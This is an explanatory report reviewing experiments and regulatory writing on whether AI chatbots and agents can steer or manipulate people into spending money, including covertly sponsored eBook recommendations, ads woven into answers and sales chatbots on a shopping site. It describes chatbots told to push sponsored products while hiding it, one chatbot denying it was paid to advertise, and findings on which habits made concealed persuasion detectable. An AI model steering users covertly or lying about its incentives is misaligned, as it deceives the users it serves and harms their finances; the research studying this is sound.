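# Can AI persuade people to spend their savings? Evidence on manipulation at scale, and the law

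## What would it mean for an AI to drive people to spend their savings?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. In commerce, it includes chatbots that recommend products, sales assistants on shop websites, and messages that criminals write with AI to get money from a victim's bank account. Researchers came to the subject largely through politics, and most of their experiments measure opinions. Far fewer measure what people do with their money, and even fewer measure what they do with their savings.

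The AI systems in question are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text, can hold a conversation, and run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company that puts one on its website gives it written instructions, which the customer normally doesn't see. The model composes each reply itself from those instructions and what the customer has typed so far, which an advertisement can't do. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) points out that a chatbot can change its approach mid-conversation, that influence can build up in small steps over a long conversation, and that no human reviews most of what passes between chatbots and their users.

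An AI agent is an LLM that also takes actions over many steps, such as sending messages, running a campaign or making a purchase. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, explains that chatbots mainly generate responses, while agents decide what to do next and do it, which may include paying for things on the user's behalf. In March 2026 the CMA found that most agents in consumer markets still did narrow jobs, often with a person confirming each step. The difference matters for savings because a chatbot has to persuade somebody to move the money, while an agent with authority to pay could waste its owner's money without persuading the owner of anything.

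Sellers, companies that run AI assistants, and fraudsters might all want to use AI to persuade people to spend their savings. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) lists recommending products and managing marketing campaigns among the things businesses might use agents for. Customers who talk to a shop's assistant at least know whose assistant it is, but users of a general-purpose assistant may take it for an adviser. *Agentic AI and consumers* warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer people to products that are more profitable but suit them less. Many companies have begun to place sponsored content in chatbot conversations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Fraudsters may have no product at all, and the same report documents criminals using AI-generated content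 to get people to send money. On evidence up to December 2025, though, it found little systematic proof that AI manipulation outside the laboratory was widespread, or that it worked better than manipulation by humans.

### From a changed belief to an emptied account

"Driving people to spend their savings" combines several outcomes that can happen separately. An AI can change what someone believes about a product, change which of two products they choose, or lead them to buy something they would not otherwise have bought. It can also increase their total spending or lead them to draw down their savings.

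A hypothetical household brings home £3,000 a month, spends £2,700 of it and has £10,000 in the bank. This month's £2,700 includes £400 for a washing machine, and the household asks a chatbot which one to buy.

| What the chatbot brings about | Spending this month | Savings at the month's end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £2,700 | £10,300 |
| The household comes to think brand B more reliable than brand A | £2,700 | £10,300 |
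| It buys brand B for £400 instead of brand A for £400 | £2,700 | £10,300 |
| It also buys a £250 tumble dryer, and cancels a £250 weekend away | £2,700 | £10,300 |
| It buys the dryer and cancels nothing | £2,950 | £10,050 |
| It buys the dryer and a £600 television, and cancels nothing | £3,550 | £9,450 |

An experimenter who recorded only the brand of washing machine would count the chatbot as a complete success, even though the household's finances had not changed. The household still adds to its savings after buying the unplanned dryer, but more slowly. Its savings fall only if the extra spending exceeds £300, the gap between its income and its ordinary spending. A household that spends everything it earns would have to pay for the dryer from savings or with a credit card. If a household would have bought the dryer in the spring anyway, its spending for the year has not changed.

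These gaps also appear in real data. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge some of them to sign real petitions and give money to the organisations behind them. In the second of two experiments, people urged to sign were 19.7 percentage points more likely to do so than those who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures.

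Fifteen and eight data points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Effects on opinion also sometimes extend to action. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue (2026)* reports that AI's advantage over professional canvassers carried over to charitable giving, in a test where the researchers gave the model a strategy designed for donations. Still, a large effect on what people think is a poor basis for predicting what they will do. The sums were also small. In the first petition experiment, a persuasive conversation raised the average donation by 8 pence.

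An AI that changes which product people choose does not necessarily make them spend more. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had people discuss two products with a shopping assistant instructed to favour one of them. They estimated that about 36% would have chosen differently had the assistant favoured the other product. The purchase was hypothetical and the choice was between two products, so the experiment could measure switching but not extra spending. The researchers also expect chatbots to increase spending, which is a reasonable worry. They distinguish upselling, where the buyer takes a more expensive version, from creating demand, and imagine a user who asks about nearby weekend trips, hears from the chatbot that the weather is unreliable, and ends up booking flights.

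Retail researchers have faced the same difficulty. In *Decomposing the sales promotion bump with store data*, van Heerde, Leeflang and Wittink (2004) used four sets of shop-scanner records to break down the jump in sales during a promotion. On average, about a third came from other brands, a third from purchases that shoppers had moved from other weeks, and a third from growth in the product category. So if an offer sells 300 extra packets of coffee, perhaps 100 are coffee that nobody would otherwise have bought. Shoppers may have bought even those 100 instead of tea or a cinema ticket. The proportions may differ for sales that an AI brings in, but a shop's sales records still wouldn't show a household's total spending or its bank balance.

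The household can also lose savings without changing what it buys. If it moves £5,000 into a fund that then halves in value, it loses £2,500. If it sends the £5,000 to a fraudster, it loses the whole sum. Evidence about brand choices and shopping baskets is of little use in either case, so investment decisions and fraud need separate evidence.

### Persuasion, manipulation and steering

Most of this research uses "persuasion" broadly, to mean any communication intended to change what someone believes or does. Steering is narrower. It moves a buyer from one option to another, and doesn't necessarily raise what they spend. It can be open, as when a shop assistant says which kettle she would pick. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for example through false urgency, guilt or hidden motives.

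In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Manipulation always involves process harm, because the attempt itself fails to respect a person's ability to think a decision through. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes the person's belief or behaviour in a way that goes against their own interest.

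Manipulation and financial loss can each occur without the other. If a chatbot falsely tells a shopper that an offer ends in ten minutes, there is process harm but no outcome harm if she buys nothing, or if she hurries into buying a fridge she needed anyway at a fair price. If a chatbot gives a saver accurate facts about a fund, including its risks, and he invests before the market falls, he has a bad outcome without having been manipulated. El-Sayed and colleagues make the same point with the example of a parent who is persuaded, on good evidence, to serve a nutritious meal to a child with an undiscovered allergy. Counting manipulative phrases in a transcript and counting pounds lost are therefore separate measurements. In the DeepMind experiments, at least, more manipulative phrases did not reliably mean more success.

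All this assumes that one can tell manipulation from a good sales argument, and philosophers have not agreed on how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, updated March 2026) reviews the main proposals and finds problems with each. One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal messages and hypnosis but misses most everyday cases. If it is widened to any non-rational influence, it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Some philosophers say that manipulation is hidden influence, but the target of a guilt trip usually notices it. Others treat it as trickery, which plants a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. That fits an exaggerated sales claim but not nagging, which looks more like pressure that stops short of coercion. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure"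 includes both, but doesn't explain why a single word covers them. A few philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, have concluded that no strict definition exists.

Selling has been one of the main subjects of debate about manipulation. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising the manipulation of consumer desire, and Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp argued that advertising can manipulate when it does more than inform. Robert Arrington replied that it very rarely does, and Michael Phillips used empirical studies to argue that critics vastly overestimate its power. Even accurate information may be manipulative, because the seller chooses which facts to give. For example, a chatbot might list five true advantages of an extended warranty but leave out that the manufacturer already covers the first two years. This is manipulation on the trickery account if the buyer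 comes away with a false impression, but not on the pressure account.

El-Sayed and colleagues, whose definitions the DeepMind experiments use, admit that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests what is probably the best way around this problem: worry less about the word "manipulation", name the feature that prompted the accusation, and ask whether that kind of influence is objectionable. One can check a transcript for features such as a false deadline or a concealed commission.

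### How to read the experiments

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to talk to the persuasive AI or not. The groups are then alike on average in income, caution and everything else, so any later difference between them beyond what chance would produce comes from the AI. Random assignment is important in studies of shopping because people who open a shop's chatbot may already be closer to buying than people who ignore it. Simply comparing the two groups would then count sales that would have happened anyway as the chatbot's effect.

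An experiment's result depends partly on what the control group, the people who don't get the treatment, received instead. In the petition experiments, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so the result compares persuasion with no persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group one-sided information cards, so their result measures what a conversation adds to slanted text. The same chatbot could therefore seem highly persuasive in one design and only weakly persuasive in the other.

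Preregistration means researchers put their hypotheses and planned analysis on record before they collect the data. This makes it harder to measure ten outcomes and report only the one that came out well.

*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 77 studies and found that people overstate what they would pay by 21% on average when no real money is involved, and by more for higher-valued products. This figure can't be used to correct a chatbot's measured effect, because it concerns stated prices and not susceptibility to persuasion. But it suggests that hypothetical money misleads most when the sums are large, as they are with savings. When experiments do use real money, the sums are tiny. In the DeepMind finance task, British participants allocated a hypothetical £1,000 and then decided what to do with a real bonus of £1.

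Studies mainly report results in percentage points or as odds ratios. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 20% to 30% is 10 percentage points. An odds ratio compares odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means no effect. A ratio of 2 raises a purchase rate of 1% to about 2%, but a rate of 50% only to about 67%, so the size of the change depends on the starting rate. Most studies also give a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data. If that range includes zero percentage points, or an odds ratio of 1, the study has shown neither that there is an effect nor that there is none.

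### Many small losses or a few large ones

A total of £10 million could come from a million people each spending £10 more than they otherwise would, or from 500 people each losing £20,000. Either could count as manipulation "at scale", but hardly anyone in the first group would notice, while some in the second would have lost their retirement savings.

Experiments suit the first kind of harm because they compare averages, and a large enough trial can detect a small average change. Akbulut and colleagues defend their use of low stakes partly on the ground that slight harm to each person may add up to large harm across a society. Rare, severe losses are harder to study this way. If 500 people in every million fall victim, a trial with 2,000 participants would contain one victim on average, and no ethics board would let researchers cause that person to lose £20,000. Evidence about losses of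 that size has to come from police reports, complaints and court cases. These can establish that somebody lost the money, but they have no control group, so they rarely show whether an ordinary con would have worked just as well without the AI.

Reaching people is a further obstacle, and it is harder for some than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and that outside the laboratory people have more to lose from being wrong and may hear competing views. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to sit through conversations of about seven minutes, and suspect that in practice AI persuasion is limited more by the difficulty of winning attention than by that of finding the right technique. A small online seller has to pay for attention that the company behind a popular assistant already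 has. ChatGPT, for example, had about 700 million weekly users in 2025. A fraudster also has to find people who will answer, but can make a living from very few of them.

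## Can a chatbot steer what people buy without their noticing?

A chatbot can steer people towards a product without most of them noticing, at least when the product is a cheap book and they have nobody else to ask. In early 2026 researchers gave chatbots secret instructions to promote certain eBooks, and 61% of shoppers chose one, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Fewer than a quarter of those shoppers reported any bias. But when the researchers offered them a dollar in place of the book, they kept the book about as often as people who had used an ordinary search page. The chatbots changed which book people picked, but there was no clear sign that they made anyone want a book more.

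### An early demonstration with two novels

Werner and colleagues had shown two years earlier that this kind of steering was possible. In January 2024 they tested 528 British participants with an assistant built on GPT-4, then one of the most advanced models. Participants considered two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, which had similar prices and ratings on Amazon. Using two books by the same author made it less likely that participants would already strongly prefer one. They had ten minutes to question the assistant and could earn a bonus by answering questions about the books afterwards, which gave them a reason to pay attention. The researchers instructed the assistant to stress one novel's strengths and play down its weaknesses, but not to lie.

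One participant told the assistant that they liked fantasy and crime best. The assistant acknowledged that this pointed to *Kafka on the Shore*, in which cats talk and fish rain from the sky. But it had instructions to favour *Norwegian Wood*, so it added that it is always exciting to venture outside one's usual genres. When the participant agreed, it recommended *Norwegian Wood* as a match for their "adventurous spirit". The assistant said nothing false about either book, but it used the participant's stated preference as a reason to buy a book that didn't match it.

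The share of people whose choice depended on the steering, 36%, is the difference between two groups that the assistant pushed in opposite directions. Nobody talked to a neutral assistant, so a push in one direction probably changed fewer than 36% of choices.

Most participants noticed the steering, despite the phrase "without detection" in the study's title. When asked afterwards whether the assistant had tried to influence them, with money for a correct answer, 61% said yes, and nearly all of them named the right book. They had some help, because they had read in the instructions that the assistant served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others. The steering also worked on people who noticed it, though somewhat less well, possibly because people can recognise a sales pitch and still find its reasons persuasive.

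### One book in five

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a setting much closer to a real shop. The researchers recruited 2,012 people in the US who read eBooks at least weekly, and let each choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles priced between $2.99 and $10. When a shopper described what they wanted, the chatbot searched the catalogue for the five closest matches, and the system secretly marked one of them, at random, as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, so shoppers who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

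The researchers compared five ways of shopping:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page that listed the sponsored books first.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's own description for every book.
- **Chat persuasion:** a chatbot with instructions to "strongly nudge" shoppers towards the sponsored book and never reveal that it was doing so.
- **Labelled persuasion:** a chatbot that pushed just as hard, but with a warning beforehand that it would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label beside each of them.
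- **Concealed persuasion:** a chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly enough that shoppers would not suspect anything.

About 400 people shopped in each way. Those who used a chatbot got one of five models at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or one of two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

| Way of shopping | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after learning the truth |
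|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2%. This increase of 34 percentage points is the fairest measure of the effect of persuasion because both groups used the same chat window. The share was also nearly three times that among people using the search page, which is the comparison Salvi and colleagues emphasise. But listing sponsored books first on that page had no significant effect in this experiment, so they are comparing persuasion with a kind of advertising that hardly worked.

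All five models could steer shoppers toward sponsored books. Under plain persuasion, the share choosing a sponsored book ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. The differences between models were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. But each model served only about 80 shoppers in each version, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference of 15 points.

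When the models concealed their persuasion, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by about 20 points, but it remained well above the share under neutral placement.

### What the detection score measures

After choosing a book, shoppers said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then looked at a list of every book the system had shown them and picked the ones they thought it had favoured. Their score was the proportion of these picks that were sponsored, so a shopper who picked two books and was right about one scored 50%. Shoppers who reported no bias scored zero.

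The average under plain persuasion was 17.9% because only 22.3% of shoppers reported bias, and on average 80% of the books they named were sponsored. People who suspected bias could usually tell which book the chatbot was pushing, but most people suspected nothing. Under concealed persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 11.7% who did so after using the search page. Many of those search users were probably guessing, since they identified sponsored books little better than chance.

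The 35.1% for labelled persuasion is the share of shoppers who reported bias, so the other two thirds may still have noticed the labels. Someone who saw "Sponsored" next to a book might have thought of it as ordinary advertising and answered no when asked about bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suspect that shoppers registered the label but didn't connect it with the chatbot's advice.

These scores also aren't directly comparable with the 61% who noticed the steering in the Murakami experiment, because those participants knew about the seller's interest, had only two books to think about, and could earn money by answering correctly. How many people notice steering seems to depend a good deal on what they know in advance and how the researchers ask.

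### How the chatbots did it

Salvi and colleagues sorted what the chatbots wrote about each book into eleven strategies, six that promote a book and five that disparage it. Three LLMs labelled all the descriptions from the persuasion conversations, and the researchers counted a strategy as present only if all three agreed. On a sample of 75 descriptions, these labels closely matched those of two human readers.

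Under plain persuasion, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for unsponsored ones. They were also 65 points more likely to tie sponsored books to the shopper's own tastes, and 43 points more likely to make claims about the books' reception that nobody could check against the catalogue. Unsponsored books were 55 points more likely to get caveats and warnings, and 42 points more likely to get flat descriptions that gave no reason to be interested. On average, the chatbots wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book. Demonstrably false praise was rare, with a difference of only 3 points.

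Making the alternatives less appealing seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored book. Caveats about the other books were the best predictor that a shopper would choose a sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions of the other books and then personalisation. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own strategies, and some shoppers may have both drawn more caveats from the chatbot and been easier to persuade. Extravagant praise was also so common that the researchers could hardly tell whether it made a difference. Still, it's plausible that someone choosing among five suitable books mostly needs reasons to reject four of them.

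If a chatbot steers shoppers through selective criticism, checking its statements for falsehoods would miss most of the steering. For example, it may be fair to say that some readers found a novel slow. But the chatbot misleads the shopper by making such remarks about four books and not the fifth, and she would have to compare all five descriptions to notice.

The concealed version shows which habits gave the chatbots away, or at least which ones the models treated as giveaways. The instructions included keeping descriptions to similar lengths, and the gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8. The gap in personalisation halved. Changes in the eleven strategies statistically account for a little over half of the lost persuasion. Strategies and measures of style, such as word count and how confident the language sounded, together account for nearly all of it.

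### Shoppers did not keep their books more often

A free book costs the chooser nothing, so the researchers also tested how much people wanted the one they had chosen. Before explaining the purpose of the study, they let every shopper either keep the book or take $1 instead. They had settled on $1 after a pilot in which nearly everybody took $2. Even at $1, only about 36% kept the book. The average price in the catalogue was $7.40, so most of these regular readers gave up a book worth several times the cash, minutes after picking it themselves. (Because of a logistical problem, the researchers later paid people the price of the book instead of sending it, but nobody knew this when making the choice.)

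The share of shoppers who kept their book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7%, with no significant difference between any two ways of shopping. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that chatbots would get more people to keep a book. Out of every 100 shoppers, persuasion led 39 more to choose a sponsored title than search did, but only about five more to keep any title at all. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from about 5 fewer to 14 more, so the difference could easily be due to chance, though a worthwhile increase in sales remains possible.

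The experiment gives strong evidence that shoppers switched between products, but not that they bought more. A publisher might still pay to have shoppers choose its book over a rival's.

Salvi and colleagues argue that shoppers would have readily swapped the book for cash if they had only complied superficially, so the chatbots must have genuinely convinced them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes the result more cautiously, as the absence of a significant decline in this one measure. The cautious reading is better. Each group's figure covers everyone in the group, including the 39% of the persuasion group who had chosen an unsponsored book. All five books on offer were also the closest matches to the shopper's request, from a catalogue of well-liked titles. Shoppers might have been almost as happy with any of the five, in which case they could keep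 the sponsored book as often as any other even if the chatbot had not convinced them of much.

The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose, told shoppers which books it had promoted, and let them decide again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3 points under chat placement, and by a statistically insignificant 1 point under search.

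The five-point drop looks small because it is a share of all shoppers, most of whom had already taken the dollar. Of the roughly 152 people in the plain persuasion group who had kept their book, 26 now switched to the cash, or about one in six. Five people switched the other way. Some of the 26 may have decided that they did not want the book, while others may have resented the deception. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels, so they evidently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

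### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

People expect to see products when they open a shopping assistant, but not when they ask a chatbot for help with a cover letter. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied the second situation using a chatbot built to work personalised advertisements into its replies. The system identified the topic of each request and inferred the user's age, gender, occupation, interests and personality from the conversation. It then picked a product at random from ten that fitted the topic, and the model wrote it into the answer.

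Researchers told 179 American participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality, and had them write stories, plan meals, draft letters and then chat freely. Some participants got no advertisements, some got unlabelled ones, and some got advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom of the reply. Half the people in each advertising condition used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5, making six groups of about 30 people.

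Between two thirds and seven eighths of the participants who got advertisements noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Several assumed the chatbot had mentioned LinkedIn or Coursera because they were popular and trustworthy. Others thought the advertisers' links were references, and one said the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". This may be why people who got unlabelled advertisements from GPT-4o rated it more credible and helpful than those who got GPT-4o without advertisements did.

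GPT-3.5, the weaker model, was less skilful at advertising than GPT-4o. It struggled when users asked it to stop advertising, and participants thought worst of the products when it promoted them without a label. GPT-4o tended to recognise the user's frustration and prioritise helping. Some advertisements also appeared in awkward places. One participant found an advertisement for the design company Canva in a teacher's cover letter, written as a sentence about the teacher's creative hobbies.

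Participants became more critical once the researchers raised the subject of advertising. They called the practice manipulative and intrusive, and some said they felt tricked. Each group had only about 30 people, so the differences in ratings are only suggestive. The study also measured impressions rather than purchases, and just seven participants clicked on any link in a reply. Its main contribution is to show why people might not notice an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. The advertisement can look like supporting detail that makes the answer seem better.

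### Do "Sponsored" labels protect buyers?

Labels have done little to protect buyers in these experiments. In the eBook study, the share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5% when a warning and labels were added. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and the plausible effects range from a reduction of 15 points to a small increase. The researchers also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison a little less reliable than one within a single round. But most of the effect of persuasion remained even with the labels. Labelled persuasion drew 29 percentage points more shoppers to sponsored books than neutral placement did, a gap far too large to be chance.

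One reason may be that the label marks only the sponsored book, while much of the persuasion consists of lukewarm remarks about the other four. The models also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

People can also miss a label. *Ads That Talk Back*, a later presentation by Tang, Sun and colleagues of their study of the chatbot that advertised inside its answers, reports that only 51.7% of the people who had the "Sponsored" link noticed it. Hardly anyone clicked on it, but around 18 participants questioned the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and later complained that it had said no. Tang and colleagues conclude that users should be able to ask about advertising and control it within the conversation, which seems sensible as long as the chatbot answers truthfully.

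Showing people a chatbot's instructions may work better than just labelling it as AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Without a label, the chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent "AI-generated" label, modelled on the notice that EU law now requires, made no difference, probably because at least 98% of participants already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. In that group the effect fell by half, to 6.3 points.

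This suggests that a disclosure helps when it tells people something they didn't know about the chatbot's goal. But the experiment measured opinions on policy, so the finding may not apply to shopping, where the evidence is less encouraging. Participants in the Murakami study knew that the assistant worked for a seller, and it still steered them, although the study had no uninformed group to show how much worse they would have done without knowing. The eBook shoppers were also warned that the chatbot would promote some products. Neither group saw the chatbot's exact instructions, and companies have no obvious reason to disclose them. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares people's preferences about where advertisements appear in chatbot answers, notes that there has been little systematic research on disclosure.

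### From free eBooks to ordinary shopping

The eBook experiment measures what a company could do if it ordered its chatbot to persuade, not what chatbots in shops do now. The researchers told the models to push sponsored books hard and said that participants had consented to deception. That assurance might make a model more willing to deceive, and no real shop could honestly give it. For a company that only shows a paid product first, with a neutral description, the relevant figure is the 26.8% under chat placement, not the 61.2% under persuasion.

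However, such blunt orders may not be necessary. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after only a gentle nudge from the operator. It also reports that a short request from the user for a table stopped the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. The tests involved no human shoppers, so they don't show how many people would have bought the more expensive flight or thought to ask for a table.

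The stakes in the eBook experiment were very low, since shoppers paid nothing and risked only choosing a book they didn't enjoy. Someone spending £900 on a laptop has more reason to read reviews and be suspicious of enthusiastic recommendations. Salvi and colleagues say they can't tell from their experiment whether the results hold for higher-stakes purchases, including financial products. They also point out that the experiment could understate the effect, because they chose the sponsored books at random. A real advertiser would promote each product to the people most likely to want it, and might persuade more of them.

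The researchers also asked shoppers not to look the books up online and banned them from using other AI tools. Caveats about four out of five books are much less effective if a second assistant, or a friend who has read one of them, contradicts them. Everybody had to pick something, so nobody could put off the decision. The experiment also covered only one session. Repeated use might build trust that makes people easier to steer, or teach them to discount the chatbot's praise.

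Data from everyday chatbot use suggests a more modest effect. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) matched volunteers' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their web browsing. In the week after an assistant recommended a brand that the user had not recently searched for or visited, 7.2% of users searched for it on Google, compared with 2.9% in similar periods before the recommendation. The share who visited a shop's page for the brand rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Rival brands that the assistant left out of the same reply gained much less, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to users already being in the mood to shop.

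The study has no random assignment, so some users may have had the brand in mind before they asked. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a company with a commercial interest in how assistants mention brands, and they don't disclose how many people they studied. They also couldn't see purchases. The rise of 1 percentage point isn't comparable with the 34 points in the eBook experiment, where the chatbot was set up to persuade and every participant had to choose a book. People who hear about a brand from a chatbot are usually free to do nothing, and in these data more than nine in ten didn't search for it.

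## Do people spend more in total when AI helps to sell?

AI can raise what people spend at a particular shop, but in the largest field experiments so far the increase was about $5 per customer a year. The eBook experiment couldn't measure changes in spending, because every shopper chose one free book. Other researchers have let people keep the money they don't spend, or tracked millions of customers on a real shopping site, but none of them followed customers to other shops or looked at their savings.

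### A €15 clothing budget

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. They randomly assigned each person to shop with ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a customised ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products within the budget.

People who used a chatbot spent more than people who searched. The customised ChatGPT had the largest effect, raising spending by more than €1 on average, or about 7% of the budget. Participants could have kept that extra money, and spending it didn't get them measurably better products, since the products chosen had similar Amazon ratings in all four groups. Ratings are only a rough guide to quality, though, and may not reflect how well a T-shirt lasts.

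Zac and Gal propose two explanations. The first is that the chatbots favoured established brands, whereas Amazon's search tends to favour best sellers. Established brands can charge more because people recognise the name, so this could raise spending even when nobody has told the chatbot to sell anything. The second is wording. The customised ChatGPT used slightly warmer and more emotional language, and told one participant who wanted a black T-shirt that paying more for better quality "might save you in the long run". Zac and Gal didn't vary brands and wording separately, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed.

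Participants who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched, even though they reported less trust and found the task harder. Greater trust or enjoyment therefore does not explain the extra spending.

The experiment shows that a chatbot can get people to choose a more expensive version of something they are already buying, but not that it can get them to buy more things. Participants were also spending the researchers' money, and people may be more careful with their own. The experiment had about 66 people in each group and a ceiling of €15, so it is a poor guide to how much more a chatbot could get people to spend on a larger purchase, such as a sofa.

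### Seven experiments on a shopping platform

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven much larger randomised trials that a company ran on its cross-border shopping site, one of the world's biggest, between September 2023 and June 2024. The site's customers, who are in more than 100 countries, mostly place small, cheap orders. In each trial, some customers or products got the service with generative AI added, while the others got the usual service at the same prices.

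Five of the trials measured sales. The percentages below are changes relative to the comparison group. The conversion rate is the share of customers who bought something, or the share of advertised products that sold.

| Use of AI | What the comparison group got | Size of trial | Change in sales | Change in conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering questions before a purchase | An automatic notice that no help was available | 44,614 customers | +16.3% | +21.7% |
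| Interpreting search queries | Basic translation of the query | 1.8 million customers | +2.9% | +1.2% |
| Product descriptions | The existing description, if there was one | 4.8 million customers | +2.1% | +1.3% |
| Push messages to phones | Standard messages written by staff | 13.7 million customers | +1.6%, not significant | +3.0% |
| Titles of Google advertisements | The sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products | −4.5%, not significant | −2.3%, not significant |

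The remaining two trials measured outcomes other than sales. The company's own analysts report that AI raised the success rate in disputes over reversed card payments by 15%, and that live translation raised customer satisfaction with the help desk by 5.2%.

The chatbot produced the most striking result, a 16.3% rise in sales per customer over the two months, from about $1.69 to $1.96 (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 28%). But most customers in the comparison group got no answer to the questions they asked before buying, because the platform kept its human agents for problems after a sale. Some of these customers may have left in annoyance, which would make the chatbot look better than it was.

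So Fang and colleagues also compared the chatbot with human agents. Sales were 3.7% higher with the chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the share of customers who bought something was almost identical. Plausible effects range from about 6% lower sales to 14% higher, so the trial doesn't prove that the two were equally good. It does suggest that most of the 16.3% increase came from answering customers at all. When the chatbot passed difficult questions to a person, sales were 11.5% higher than with human agents alone, though this was only marginally significant. The human agents were ordinary support staff, so the trial doesn't show how AI compares with skilled human persuaders.

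The smaller gains also depended on how poor the existing service was. The search trial covered Arabic, Japanese and Polish, languages that the platform had served badly. The platform had translated queries more or less literally, while the AI system was designed to infer what the customer wanted. Customers using the new system looked at slightly fewer products before buying. Among products described in English, AI-written text raised sales by 6.5% where the original description was missing or shorter than 50 words, but produced no significant gain where it was longer.

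AI had no detectable effect on total sales in the advertising trials. In the push-message trial, AI wrote nearly 2.7 million different messages, compared with about 2,000 written by staff. Clicks and purchases both rose by about 3%, but so few people buy after a push message that this amounted to about five extra buyers per 100,000 recipients. Only around 40% of the people in the AI group received an AI-written message, which probably diluted the effect. In the Google trial, AI-written titles got fewer views and clicks than the sellers' own. One rewrite removed "New Arrival" from the start of a sunglasses title, perhaps making it more informative but less eye-catching.

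### More buyers, but no larger orders

In all four trials where estimated sales rose, more people bought something, but the average amount each buyer spent did not change significantly. With the chatbot, the share of customers who bought something rose from about 6% to a little over 7%, while the average buyer spent 4.5% less, a difference that could be due to chance. In the clothing experiment, by contrast, chatbots led people to choose more expensive items.

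Buyers' average spending stayed flat, but it should have risen if the platform's AI had worked mainly by upselling. The flat average fits a simpler explanation, that some people were undecided about a cheap item and bought it once they had an answer to their question. It doesn't rule out upselling, because the extra buyers may have placed unusually small orders, which would lower the average and could hide an increase among people who would have bought anyway.

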